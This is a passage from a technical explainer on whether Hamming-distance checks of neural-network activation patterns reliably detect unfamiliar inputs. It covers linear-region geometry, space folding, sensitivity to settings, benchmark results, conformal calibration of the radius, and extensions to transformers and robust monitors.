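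Inputs with the same full pattern lie in an intersection of half-spaces, one for each hidden neuron, as Hein and colleagues write out in their proof. This region is convex, so it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The network computes a single affine map throughout the region. If a new input has exactly the same full pattern as a training image, the network therefore applies the same formula to both and to every input on the line between them.

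But the same formula can give different classes. Suppose two neurons output *x*₁ and *x*₂ when these are positive, and these outputs are the scores for two classes. The inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2) both have the pattern 11, but the network assigns the first to class 1 and the second to class 2. The same problem occurred with the retina images whose single-layer pattern was stored under both "diseased" and "healthy".

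The guarantee also doesn't cover the size of the region. Yahiaoui and colleagues cite experiments by Novak and colleagues in which networks that generalised well had larger regions around the data, while networks trained on random labels had many small ones. A distance of 5 may therefore span very different amounts of input space in two networks, so a radius that works for one may not work for the other.

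### What one flipped bit changes

Suppose a new input's full pattern differs from a stored one in a single bit. For a fixed pattern, the class scores are *Ax* + *b*, where *x* is the input, *b* is a list of constants and *A* is the matrix

A = W_out D_L W_L ⋯ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁

Each *W* holds the weights of one layer. Each *D* is a diagonal matrix of that layer's bits, where a 1 keeps a neuron's value and a 0 sets it to zero.

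Now switch neuron *j* in layer *i* from off to on and leave all the other bits alone. Only one entry of *D*ᵢ changes, from 0 to 1. Multiplying out the two products and subtracting one from the other gives

A′ − A = u vᵀ

Here *v*ᵀ is row *j* of *W*ᵢ *D*ᵢ₋₁ ⋯ *W*₁, which shows how the neuron's sum depends on each input value. The vector *u* is column *j* of *W*_out *D*_L ⋯ *W*ᵢ₊₁, which shows how much each class score rises when the neuron's output rises by one. The change in row *k* and column *m* of *A* is therefore *u*ₖ*v*ₘ. Every row of the difference is a multiple of the same vector *v*ᵀ, and mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one. (If no later neuron passes the value on, *u* is zero and nothing changes.)

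Yahiaoui and colleagues prove this as a lemma. They also claim that a small distance implies "subtle, low-dimensional differences" in the learned representation, even when the inputs are far apart. The lemma implies that the differences are low-dimensional but not that they are subtle, because rank only counts the independent directions in which the map changes. The size of the change depends on the lengths of *u* and *v*.

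Two inputs at a small Hamming distance can get different predictions. Suppose class B always has a score of 5 and class A's score is 100 · max(0, *x* − 1), which takes a single neuron. At *x* = 0.9 the neuron is off, the scores are 0 for A and 5 for B, and the network predicts B with 99.3% confidence. At *x* = 1.1 the neuron is on, the scores are 10 and 5, and it predicts A with the same confidence. The two patterns are at Hamming distance 1. Conversely, 50 neurons that each have a weight of 0.01 could all switch on and barely affect the scores.

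The scores don't jump when a bit flips, because the old and new formulas differ by *u* times the neuron's sum, which is zero at the boundary. The difference grows as the input moves further past the boundary. A neuron that switches on adds 1 to the Hamming distance whether its sum is barely above zero and has almost no effect on the scores, or is far above zero and may have changed the answer.

The low-dimensional part of the claim also weakens quickly as more bits flip. Flipping *k* bits changes *A* by a matrix of rank at most *k*. In a network with ten classes, *A* has only ten rows, so any change to it has rank at most ten. Once ten bits differ, the lemma no longer restricts the change in the class scores, though it still restricts the change in a wide hidden layer with, say, 512 neurons.

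### One late layer is not the whole network

Most of the monitors described earlier record a single layer near the output, and often only some of its neurons. Such a pattern determines only the last step of the calculation. NAP's bits don't record ReLU states at all, because their cut-off is a percentile.

Even a network with one input *x* can show what gets lost. Its first layer has two neurons, one that passes on *x* when *x* is positive and one that passes on −*x* when *x* is negative. Their outputs add up to |*x*|. A second-layer neuron subtracts 2 from this sum and applies ReLU, so the network outputs max(0, |*x*| − 2).

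| Input | First-layer bits | Second-layer bit | Slope of the output | Full-pattern distance from −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 01 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | +1 | 2 |

A monitor on the second layer can't distinguish −3 from 3, because the neuron is on for both. Yet the network applies a different formula to each, and as *x* increases, its output falls near one and rises near the other. The inputs that turn the neuron on don't form a convex region either, since it is off everywhere between −2 and 2.

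Ignoring the sign may be correct. If *x* were an object's position to the left or right of centre, and only its distance from the centre mattered, the network should treat −3 and 3 alike. But if training covered only the right-hand side, the monitor would accept inputs from the left without any evidence that the network handles them correctly.

### Far from the data, the distance stops growing

Hamming distance can also rank inputs in the wrong order. Suppose four neurons test whether *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 are positive, and the only training point is (2, 1).

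| Input | The four sums | Pattern | Hamming distance from (2, 1) | Euclidean distance from (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2, 1, 1, 2 | 1111 | 0 | 0 |
| (200, 100) | 200, 100, 100, 299 | 1111 | 0 | 221.4 |
| (0.6, 0.3) | 0.6, 0.3, 0.3, −0.1 | 1110 | 1 | 1.6 |

With a radius of 0, the monitor accepts the point 221 units away and raises an alarm on the one 1.6 units away. All three points lie on the same line through the origin. Multiplying an input by a positive number can't change the sign of *x*₁, *x*₂ or *x*₁ − *x*₂, so it can only change the fourth bit, whose test includes a constant. That bit stays on once the input is large enough. Monitors that record the range of each neuron's values would catch the far point.

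In every ReLU network, neurons stop switching on or off once an input has been scaled up far enough. The theorem by Hein and colleagues on overconfidence relies on this fact. From then on, the distance to the nearest stored pattern is constant too, so the monitor accepts every larger scaling of that input, however extreme, if the final pattern lies within the radius, and raises an alarm on all of them if it doesn't.

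The theorem shows that the Hamming distance can't measure how far an input is from the data, but it doesn't prove that the check must fail far from the data, because either of the two outcomes is still possible. The practical risk is greatest for inputs that, unlike pixel values, may have no upper limit, such as sensor readings or sums of money.

This weakness is not common to all classifiers. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, in which each training point's influence fades with Euclidean distance. They prove that the confidence for each of *K* classes lies within ε of 1/*K* whenever the distance *r* to the nearest training point satisfies

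r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(α / ln(1 + Kε))

The number γ sets how fast the influence fades, and α measures how much the classes' weights differ. With ten classes, γ = 1, α = 10 and ε = 0.01, every confidence lies between 9% and 11% once the input is at least 2.16 units from the nearest training point. This guarantee depends directly on distance from the data, whereas a ReLU activation pattern records only which side of each boundary an input is on.

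### Space folding

A network can also give distant inputs similar patterns without any extreme values. Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025) call this effect space folding in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*. They move from one input to another in a straight line and record the full activation pattern at points along the way. The Euclidean distance from the start grows with every step, but the Hamming distance sometimes falls.

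The small network with the output max(0, |*x*| − 2) folds its input in this way. As *x* goes from 1 to 3, its Euclidean distance from −3 grows from 4 to 6, but the full-pattern distance falls from 3 to 2. It falls because the second-layer neuron, which is on at *x* = −3 and off at *x* = 1, is on again at *x* = 3.

In a network with one hidden layer, a bit that flips as the input moves along a straight line can't flip back, because each neuron has a flat boundary, which the line crosses at most once. A neuron in a deeper layer can have a bent boundary, which a straight line may cross twice. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that when every boundary is flat, convex sets of inputs correspond to convex sets of patterns, and they conclude that a bit can flip back only if the network has at least two hidden layers.

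They measure folding with the formula

χ = 1 − (largest Hamming distance from the start) / (total number of bit flips along the path)

If every bit flips at most once, the two quantities are equal and χ is 0. In the small example, the largest distance is 3 and the path from −3 to 3 contains four flips, so χ = 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. For the second layer alone, the largest distance is 1 and there are two flips, so χ is 0.5. Leaving out layers can also hide a fold completely. On one path through CantorNet, a network built by hand to draw a fractal, χ was 0 for the first layer but 0.5 for all layers together.

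On a longer path through a more complex CantorNet, χ reached about 0.7. The largest Hamming distance was 5, which implies roughly 17 flips in total. But this network was designed to repeat the same shapes, so the result is more a demonstration than evidence about ordinary classifiers. χ was much lower for simple networks trained on MNIST.

The MNIST experiments do show that folding is common. Lewandowski and colleagues traced paths between test digits and counted how many folded at all.

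| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Share of paths with folding |
|---|---|
| 2 × 30 | 35% |
| 3 × 20 | 44% |
| 2 × 300 | 97% |
| 3 × 200 | 99% |

These percentages overstate the problem for Hamming-distance checks. A path counts as folded if even one bit flips back, and a network with 600 neurons has many more chances of that than one with 60. The degree of folding hardly changed with the networks' size. The experiment therefore shows that Hamming distance rarely grows perfectly steadily along a path. Finding out whether distant digits often end up with nearly identical patterns would require the distances between the endpoints.

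Folding may be a sign of good training. Among networks with 60 hidden neurons that reached high accuracy, the deeper ones folded more, with a correlation of 0.987 between depth and folding. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because it comes from at most six networks and from the random seed with which they performed best. Networks that failed to learn the task folded much less. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that folds reflect symmetries in the data. For instance, a network that has learned to treat an object and its mirror image as the same may give them similar patterns.

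*The Space Between* (Lewandowski, Heinzl and colleagues, 2025) extends the folding measure to activation functions other than ReLU and reports the same link between folding and accuracy. It also outlines a training method that would encourage folding. If the method works, it might improve accuracy while making Hamming distance a poorer guide to whether inputs resemble each other.

### How small is a small distance?

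A Hamming distance of 90 between two 512-bit patterns looks small, since they agree in 422 positions. Whether it is depends on how often the neurons are on. Suppose each neuron is on for a share *q* of inputs. Two unrelated patterns differ at a given position if the first has a 1 and the second a 0, which has probability *q*(1 − *q*), or the other way round, which has the same probability. For *d* neurons, the expected distance is therefore

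2q(1 − q)d

With 512 neurons and *q* = 0.5, the expected distance between two unrelated inputs is 256, so a distance of 90 would be extraordinarily small. With *q* = 0.1, the expected distance is about 92, so a distance of 90 is typical of unrelated inputs. They agree in most positions because most neurons are off for both.

The formula for the average requires the two inputs to be independent of each other, but the neurons don't have to be. It can give the wrong answer if neurons differ in how often they are on and a single average *q* is used for all of them. Suppose 256 neurons are on for 10% of inputs and the other 256 for 90%. On average, half of the neurons are on, and inserting *q* = 0.5 gives an expected distance of 256. The correct figure is about 92, because each group contributes 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 256, or about 46. Engineers can avoid this error by calculating 2*q*(1 − *q*) for each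 neuron separately and adding up the results, or by measuring the average distance between random pairs of images.

A monitor reports the distance to the nearest of many stored patterns, which is smaller than the average distance even for an unrelated input. If the neurons are independent and the stored set holds 5,000 patterns, as for one class of CIFAR-10, the smallest distance would typically be about 215 for *q* = 0.5 and about 70 for *q* = 0.1. In a real network, neurons tend to switch on and off together, which spreads the distances out and can make the smallest one even lower. A larger stored set can also lower it, so a radius chosen for 5,000 patterns may be too lenient for 50,000.

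How strict a monitor's distance limit is depends on how often the neurons are on. Cheng and colleagues accept a distance of up to 2 in a layer of 40 neurons. If each neuron is on for half of all digits, two unrelated patterns differ in 20 positions on average, so a limit of 2 is strict. If each is on for only 5% of digits, they differ in 3.8 positions on average, and the same limit is lenient. The 2018 paper doesn't report how often the neurons are on.

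### What a small distance justifies

The best evidence that a small distance is meaningful comes from the recount of the 2018 digits, where errors became more common with each step in distance. A small distance was a good reason to trust that network's answers on ordinary digits. This reason is statistical and doesn't follow from the geometry of linear regions, because the monitor recorded only the last hidden layer.

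When a new input and a training image match exactly on every hidden neuron, the network applies the same affine formula to both. A match on one late layer shows only that the same neurons in that layer are on. Neither match by itself shows that the inputs look alike, that they belong to the same class or that the network's answer is right.

A network may mistake a scooter for a car because its late layers represent the scooter as they would a car. The scooter's pattern would then be close to those of real cars, and the monitor would accept the decision. A small distance therefore can't rule out errors that arise because the network has learned to ignore the relevant difference.

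Engineers can reduce some of the other risks. They can compare each distance with the distances between random training images to see whether it is unusually small. They can also weight each flipped bit by its effect on the class scores, so that neurons with little effect count for less. Neither measure would distinguish a scooter from a car if both activate the same neurons.

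## Do detection rates hold for new data and new kinds of network?

A monitor's detection rate comes from a test on particular OOD images, but nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs a system will receive. This is a serious problem for NAP because its developers choose its settings using examples of OOD data, although they test it on a different OOD dataset. Researchers disagree about whether settings that suit one kind of unfamiliar input also suit another.

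### How sensitive NAP is to its settings

In the supplement to their paper, Olber and colleagues show that NAP's accuracy depends heavily on the percentile below which it sets a bit to 0. Using the fifth layer of a VGG network trained on Fashion-MNIST, they measured how accurately the Hamming distance separated pictures of clothing from two kinds of OOD image.

| Percentile | Accuracy on handwritten digits | Accuracy on random noise |
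|---|---|---|
| 30 | 83% | 67% |
| 90 | 64% | 79% |

An engineer who tuned this layer on digits would choose 30 and lose 12 points of accuracy on noise, while tuning it on noise would lead to a choice of 90 and a loss of 19 points on digits. The loss in operation could be larger, because the radius would also have to work on new kinds of image. The supplement labels both datasets as validation data, so each reported accuracy probably comes from a radius fitted to the same kind of image.

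Olber and colleagues found no layer or configuration that worked best for all datasets. They add that for most pairs of datasets, some combination of layer, pooling and percentile separates the two very accurately, and give four examples.

| Network | Training data | OOD data | Layer | Percentile | Pooling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 90 | average | 90% |
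| ResNet | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 9 | 30 | average | 100% |
| ResNet | TinyImageNet | random noise | 10 | 50 | average | 98% |
| VGG | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | 12 | 30 | max | 98% |

These examples show that the bits often contain the information needed for detection. But the four best settings have little in common, and three of them use average pooling even though max pooling is the recommended default. An engineer would need images of a given threat to find the right combination of settings for it.

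Other methods that use activations have the same difficulty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* (2024) describes a different detector, also abbreviated NAP. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 92.5% with the layer its developers chose and 59.0% when they multiplied that layer's score by the scores from three earlier layers.

### Does automatic configuration solve the problem?

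Olber and colleagues reply that nobody has to choose the settings by hand, because their software tries every combination in a grid and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on the validation OOD data. They justify this with a chart for the VGG network trained on Fashion-MNIST, in which combinations that do well on validation data also tend to do well on test data.

The procedure is sensible, and the correlation is some evidence for it. But the paper gives no correlation coefficient, and the chart covers only one network and one training set. The chart also averages accuracy over many OOD datasets, which can hide the trade-off in the first table. Averaged over digits and noise, a percentile of 30 scores 75% and a percentile of 90 scores 71.5%, so the two settings look almost equally good. A layer that performs poorly on every dataset will lower both the validation and the test average,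 which is enough to produce a correlation. The grid search can exclude such layers, but an engineer with one set of validation images can't use it to find out whether the best setting for those images will suit the next threat.

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) examined this problem for neural network monitors in general by comparing different ways of assembling the data used to set the alarm threshold. It concluded that monitors can't be expected to perform as well without prior knowledge of the threat as with it. Adding generic examples of threats to the tuning data sometimes made a monitor worse. According to the paper, earlier evaluations may therefore be unrepresentative, because they either tuned on data similar to the test set or used measures such as AUROC that need no threshold. NAP's test protocol doesn't tune on data similar to the test set, and its accuracy figures,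 which do require a threshold, are modest as a result.

### Independent comparisons leave Hamming distance out

The best evidence would be a comparison of a Hamming-distance monitor with its rivals by researchers who had no stake in the result, but none appears to exist. The closest candidate is *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024), which presents a software tool for tuning and comparing monitors. The tool's library has 19 monitors, including the box and Gaussian monitors from the formal-methods community, but it doesn't include the 2018 monitor or NAP.

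The tool's results still show how much a detector's performance can change with the kind of OOD data. Azeem and colleagues trained a fully connected network on MNIST and tested the detectors on altered digits and on KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters. GradNorm, which scores an input by the size of the network's gradients, had an AUROC of 89% on digits with added noise but 0% on digits with inverted colours, meaning it rated every inverted digit as more ordinary than the unaltered ones.

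The table is less reliable for ranking detectors. Two of them, Energy and MaxLogit, should order inputs in nearly the same way, because Energy uses a smoothed maximum of the class scores and MaxLogit uses the maximum itself.

| OOD data | Energy | MaxLogit | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 65% | 35% | 89% |
| More contrast | 41% | 59% | 20% |
| Inverted colours | 21% | 79% | 0% |
| Rotation | 61% | 39% | 79% |
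| KMNIST | 82% | 18% | 84% |

The two AUROCs add up to 100% in every row, so the software probably read one of the scores backwards. The nearest-vector detector's AUROC of 10% on KMNIST may have the same cause. GradNorm fails either way, because reversing its score would raise its AUROC of 0% to 100% but lower its AUROC of 89% to 11%.

In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and Arlat (2021) tested three monitoring approaches on 79 datasets, which covered new classes, noise, anomalies, shifts in the data and deliberate attacks. The monitors were no more accurate than one that raises alarms at random. Three approaches are too few to judge the whole field, but the result shows that a method can perform much worse in a broad test than in its own paper.

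NAP's three-point lead over the Mahalanobis detector could disappear with a different network or different data, as a larger lead between two other detectors did. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, Olber and colleagues found that ODIN beat a softmax threshold by nine points of AUROC (91.5% against 82.5%). *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) compared the same two detectors, also on CIFAR-10, and found that ODIN did three points worse (87.8% against 90.7%). That study used a ResNet-18 instead of a VGG-16 and different OOD images, so either change could be responsible for the reversal.

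### The best detector depends on the pair of datasets

In the doctoral thesis *Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Szyc (2022) compared popular detectors and concluded that none is best overall. The best choice depends on both the familiar and the unfamiliar dataset, and by definition an engineer doesn't know the unfamiliar one. Szyc also found that a slightly different state of the same network could drastically change a detector's performance, and therefore advises caution with published results.

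Walkowiak, Szyc and Maciejewski (2023), in *Combining Outlierness Scores and Feature Extraction Techniques*, give an example using three networks trained on CIFAR-10. For these networks, house numbers usually count as far-OOD and CIFAR-100 images as near-OOD. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how densely training examples surround an input with how densely they surround its neighbours. The table shows AUROCs.

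| Network | OOD data | Mahalanobis | Softmax threshold | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | House numbers | 92.6% | 92.2% | 95.8% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 82.0% | 87.2% | 82.5% |
| WideResNet | House numbers | 97.8% | 93.0% | 95.3% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 90.3% | 86.8% | 89.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | House numbers | 85.4% | 86.3% | 76.1% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 86.9% | 82.3% | 85.0% |

Each detector performs best in at least one case, and changing only the network can change which one is best. Szyc's thesis had described LOF as the most stable method, but with MobileNetV2 it came last on house numbers by more than nine points. Combining features from several layers raised that result from 76.1% to 92.7%, so the choice of layers can matter more than the choice of detector.

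Walkowiak and colleagues avoid choosing a single detector by applying three detectors to five kinds of features and training a small network to merge the 15 scores into one. The combination beat the individual detectors in most tests. However, the network was trained on a random 20% of the data, including images from the OOD dataset used in the test, so the results don't show that it would detect a new kind of OOD data.

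### Near-OOD and far-OOD images call for different detectors

Later benchmarks support Szyc's main conclusion, and several report near-OOD and far-OOD results separately. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), the ViM detector, which combines the class scores with the part of the features that training images rarely use, beat a softmax threshold by 7.5 points on far-OOD images for ImageNet-1K (92.7% against 85.2%) but lost by 3.9 points on near-OOD images (72.1% against 76.0%). *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025) similarly found that the strongest methods on far-OOD images had limited ability to recognise unfamiliar plankton species that resembled the familiar ones.

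Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) offer an explanation in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The last layer of a ResNet-50 for ImageNet turns 2,048 features into 1,000 class scores, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any score. Training has little influence on these directions, so they retain general information about the input. Zöngür and colleagues found that they work better than the complete features for detecting far-OOD images. For near-OOD images, detectors that adjust the activations worked better when they kept only the directions that strongly affect the scores.

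The 2018 monitor selects the neurons with the greatest effect on a class's score. This rule is reasonable for catching wrong answers, which was Cheng and colleagues' goal. But if Zöngür and colleagues' finding extends from directions to single neurons, the rule also discards much of the information that would reveal an input from an entirely different source. Nobody has tested this with on/off bits.

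Even knowing whether new data is near-OOD or far-OOD isn't enough to predict a detector's result. Stoica and colleagues score an input by how much its features must change before the network chooses another class. With CIFAR-10 as training data and a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, their detector accepted 5.7% of house-number images, and the nearest-vector detector accepted 22.4%. For photographs of places, which are also far-OOD, the rates were 48.6% and 30.4%. Their detector's AUROC averaged 93.5%. They mistakenly list the nearest-vector detector's average as 89.2%; its four results in their table average 93.1%.

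Szyc considers the usual near-OOD and far-OOD labels inaccurate because they describe how people see the images. A network can produce very different features for two photographs that look alike to a person, and similar features for images of different classes. The results above are consistent with this. For MobileNetV2, LOF detected the supposedly difficult CIFAR-100 images more easily than house numbers, and most methods in the plankton benchmark did better on near-OOD images than on far-OOD ones. For NAP, the trade-off between digits and noise shows that success on one kind of image doesn't imply success on another, whatever their labels.

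### Setting the radius without OOD examples

An engineer can set the radius from ordinary images alone, without guessing the threat. The procedure comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that derives guarantees from scores. Suppose the engineer has 999 in-distribution images that were not used to train the network or fill the stored set. The engineer computes the distance from each image's pattern to the nearest stored pattern, sorts the distances and takes the 990th smallest as the radius.

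Now a new in-distribution image arrives. If it is exchangeable with the 999 others, meaning that every order of the 1,000 images is equally likely, its distance is equally likely to occupy any of the 1,000 ranks. The monitor raises an alarm only if the new distance is larger than the 990th smallest of the others, so it must be among the ten largest of the 1,000. The probability is therefore at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. For *n* held-out images and a permitted alarm rate α, the engineer takes the distance with rank

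k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. At least 99 images are needed for a rate of 1%, and with exactly 99 the radius is the largest distance among them. A monitor with a separate radius for each class needs that many images per class.

The guarantee holds regardless of how the neurons behave or how the distances are distributed. Because Hamming distances are whole numbers, many images share the same distance, so the actual alarm rate can be well below the limit. In the recount of the 2018 digits, a radius of 1 produced alarms on 2.01% of images and a radius of 2 on 0.60%. A 1% limit would therefore usually lead to a radius of 2, the same radius Cheng and colleagues chose by looking at the errors.

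The 1% is an average over all the sets of 999 images the engineer might have drawn. Ignoring ties, 95% of these sets give a rate between about 0.5% and 1.7%. A larger set narrows this range.

NAP complicates the calculation because several layers vote. If each layer's radius allows a 1% alarm rate, three layers average at most 0.03 alarm votes per image. An alarm takes two votes, so its probability is at most 0.03 divided by 2, or 1.5%. The limit stays below 2% for any odd number of layers. Adding up the layers' distances and calibrating the total is simpler. In either case, the engineer must fix the layers and percentile beforehand or choose them with other images, because the guarantee would no longer hold if they were chosen on the same 999 images.

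Exchangeability is hard to satisfy outside the laboratory. The traffic-sign dataset has 30 pictures of each physical sign, so 999 pictures would show only about 33 signs, and a picture of a new sign would not be exchangeable with them. A change of weather or camera also breaks the condition.

#### The guarantee covers false alarms only

The calibration procedure uses no OOD images, so it can't guarantee that the monitor will detect them. A monitor that reports a random number as the distance, regardless of its input, satisfies the same 1% limit but raises an alarm on only about 1% of OOD images. If every OOD image matches a stored pattern, a properly calibrated Hamming-distance monitor detects none of them.

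*ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images for OOD research, shows how much detection can vary when each detector's threshold accepts 99% of familiar images. The table gives the average share of OOD images that each detector accepts at that threshold. GRAM, one of the detectors, looks for unusual correlations between a layer's channels.

| OOD images | GRAM | ViM | Nearest vectors |
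|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 54.6% | 66.8% | 65.5% |
| Far | 36.9% | 56.6% | 57.9% |
| Extreme | 0.0% | 31.4% | 39.0% |
| Synthetic | 2.4% | 23.9% | 35.1% |

GRAM detected every extreme image but missed more than half of the near-OOD ones. None of these detectors uses Hamming distance, so we can't predict NAP's results from these figures. But they do show that a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can detect anywhere from about a third of unfamiliar images to all of them.

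### What the learnability theorem rules out

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied whether a better algorithm could learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input from ordinary training data. In their setting, an algorithm is trained only on labelled in-distribution examples. It then receives a mixture of familiar and OOD inputs, and has to assign the familiar ones to their classes and the others to an extra class.

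They call the task learnable if, as training data increase, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error that any detector of the same type could reach, at a guaranteed rate for every mixture in a specified collection. They prove that no algorithm can succeed if the collection contains all possible mixtures, except in the trivial case where the available detectors all divide inputs into familiar and OOD in the same way.

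For example, suppose one activation pattern occurs on 10% of ordinary images and on every OOD image. If 1% of inputs are OOD, then among 1,000 inputs the pattern occurs on 99 ordinary images and 10 OOD ones, so the monitor makes fewer mistakes by accepting it. If half of the inputs are OOD, the pattern occurs on 50 ordinary images and 500 OOD ones, so the monitor makes fewer mistakes by raising an alarm. The training data are identical in both situations, so they can't show which rule is better. Tuning on extra OOD examples doesn't help if those examples are also the same in both situations.

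The ordinary and OOD images in this example can be completely different, as long as they share a pattern. Fang and colleagues also prove an impossibility result for data in which no input can be both familiar and OOD. This result requires further conditions, mainly that the detectors have limited flexibility, as networks of a fixed size do.

These theorems concern guarantees that hold for every kind of OOD data at once, and they don't show that a particular monitor will perform badly on a particular road. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable under narrower conditions, for instance when there are finitely many possible inputs, familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, and the network is large enough. Digital images are finite in number, but there are far too many of them for this result to help in practice. A claim about how well a Hamming-distance check detects unfamiliar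 inputs therefore has to name the kinds it covers, and the engineer needs a reason to believe that the system will meet only those kinds.

### When the activations are not ReLU

The case for on/off bits depends partly on ReLU. Most transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use smoother functions such as GELU, which multiplies a neuron's sum *x* by the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. At a sum of −1, GELU outputs about −0.16 and has a slope of about −0.08. Unlike a ReLU neuron, a GELU neuron with a negative sum therefore still passes on a signal, and training still adjusts its weights.

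For such a network, Olber and colleagues' argument that the pattern records which neurons an image helped to train no longer holds, and two inputs with identical bits in every layer no longer pass through the same affine function. A transformer's attention mechanism also mixes information between parts of the input in a way that no on/off pattern captures.

Many language models use SwiGLU, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers. The first, the gate, is a weighted sum passed through a smooth function similar to GELU. The second is a separate weighted sum. If the gate's sum is 2 and the second number is 3, the output is about 5.3. If the second number is −3, the output is about −5.3. A bit that records the gate's sign is the same in both cases. A bit that records the output's sign differs, but the gate's sign can't be inferred from it, because two negative factors also give a positive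 product.

In a network without ReLU, an engineer can still choose a cut-off, store the bits and count differences. NAP's percentile rule for choosing the cut-off works with any set of numbers. An alarm still means that no stored pattern lies within the radius, and calibration on held-out images still limits false alarms. Only experiments can show whether the distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

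A neuron's code can use more than a single cut-off value. *Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis* (2020) fits several bell curves to the histogram of each neuron's training values and uses one bit per curve to record whether a new value lies near its centre. If the curves are narrow and centred on −0.1 and 2, a value of 2 gives 01, while values of 1 and 50 both give 00. Unlike an ordinary on/off bit, this code shows when a value falls in a gap between the training values or far outside their range. The method uses Hamming distance to find training images that help explain a prediction, and was not designed to detect OOD inputs.

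### Transformers and language models

As of October 2026, no published work appears to have tested nearest-pattern Hamming distance as a detector on a transformer, for either images or text. Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring did well on two image transformers, but Yahiaoui and colleagues used only real values in those tests.

Some recent transformers compare binary codes internally to save computing time. *Hamming Attention Distillation* (2025) converts into bits the vectors that determine which parts of a text attend to one another. *BiHashFormer* (2026), an object detector, gives parts of an image binary codes and counts the differing bits with the same exclusive-or operation that NAP uses. Neither system compares an input with stored training patterns. BiHashFormer's training also shapes its codes to make comparisons useful, whereas a monitor has to use whatever patterns a finished network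 produces.

Research on language models has instead looked for neurons that indicate hallucinations, which are false statements that the model presents as fact. *H-Neurons* (2025) trains a simple classifier on the activation levels of a small subset of neurons. Its accuracy also depends on the test data, ranging across question collections from 71.5% to 91.1% for one of its six models and from 69.5% to 86.6% for another. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) applies a similar method to medical questions, using real-valued SwiGLU activations, and selects the best layer separately for each of its four models.

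*NeuroActiSep* (2026) is the most relevant to the choice of neurons. It picks neurons that correlate with hallucination on one dataset, then trains new classifiers on those neurons for other sets of questions. Randomly chosen neurons worked about as well unless the set was extremely small. The signal is evidently spread over many neurons, which is encouraging for Hamming distance because it adds up many small differences. But these classifiers learn from labelled examples of hallucination, which a Hamming-distance check doesn't have. A model can also hallucinate about a familiar subject, so detecting hallucinations is not the same as detecting OOD inputs.

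Several practical obstacles would remain even if the bits were informative. Hamming distance requires strings of equal length, but a transformer produces one pattern for every token (a word or part of a word), so the monitor would have to use one token's pattern or combine them all. A language model also has no short list of classes for dividing up the stored patterns. The stored set would be enormous. One layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, has 14,336 of these neurons, so the patterns for a trillion training tokens would take up about 1.8 petabytes per layer. A monitor could store only a sample, but then it might raise an alarm for a pattern far from the sample even though the model had seen something very similar in the rest of its training data.

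## Can small changes to an input mislead the check?

Two photographs of the same road have small, unimportant differences in their pixels because the light shifts and the sensor adds noise. If such a difference moves a neuron's sum across the cut-off, that neuron's bit flips, and enough flipped bits cause a false alarm. A monitor can also make the opposite error and accept an input that is far from all the training data. Fixing both errors is hard because a monitor that tolerates more changes also accepts more patterns.

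Cheng and colleagues introduced the Hamming radius in 2018 to prevent false alarms. It allows any few bits to differ, whether the neurons were barely or strongly on for the training image. The provably robust monitor that Cheng presented at the DATE conference in 2021 is more selective. It allows a bit to differ only where a small change to a training image might have flipped it.

### How the robust monitor is built

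The engineer first chooses the largest change to allow, Δ, and the layer where the change occurs. If that layer is the input, Δ limits the change in each pixel. For every training image, software then computes a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* for each monitored neuron, covering every permitted change. It compares these limits with the neuron's cut-off *c*:

- If *l* > *c*, it records 1.
- If *u* ≤ *c*, it records 0.
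- Otherwise it records a dash, meaning that either value is acceptable.

Suppose a neuron computes 2*x*₁ − *x*₂, and a training image has *x*₁ = 0.04 and *x*₂ = 0.05. The sum is 0.03, so the neuron is on. If each coordinate can change by up to Δ = 0.02, the sum is lowest when *x*₁ drops to 0.02 and *x*₂ rises to 0.07, which gives −0.03. The opposite changes give the highest sum, 0.09. This range crosses zero, so the software records a dash instead of a 1. In general, the range is the original sum plus or minus Δ times the total of the absolute weights, here 0.03 ± 0.02 × (2 + 1). With an original sum of 0.5, the range would be 0.44 to 0.56 and the neuron would keep its 1.

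For example, the pattern 1--0 covers four strings, and a BDD stores them without listing each one. In operation, the monitor computes the new input's ordinary pattern and looks it up as before.

### What the guarantee covers

Cheng proves that if the robust monitor raises an alarm, no training input is within Δ of the new input in every coordinate of the chosen layer. So if Δ applies to the pixels, changing a training image by at most Δ per pixel can never cause an alarm. If the engineer applies Δ at a hidden layer instead, the guarantee applies to that layer's values, and a tiny change in the pixels might still move them by more than Δ.

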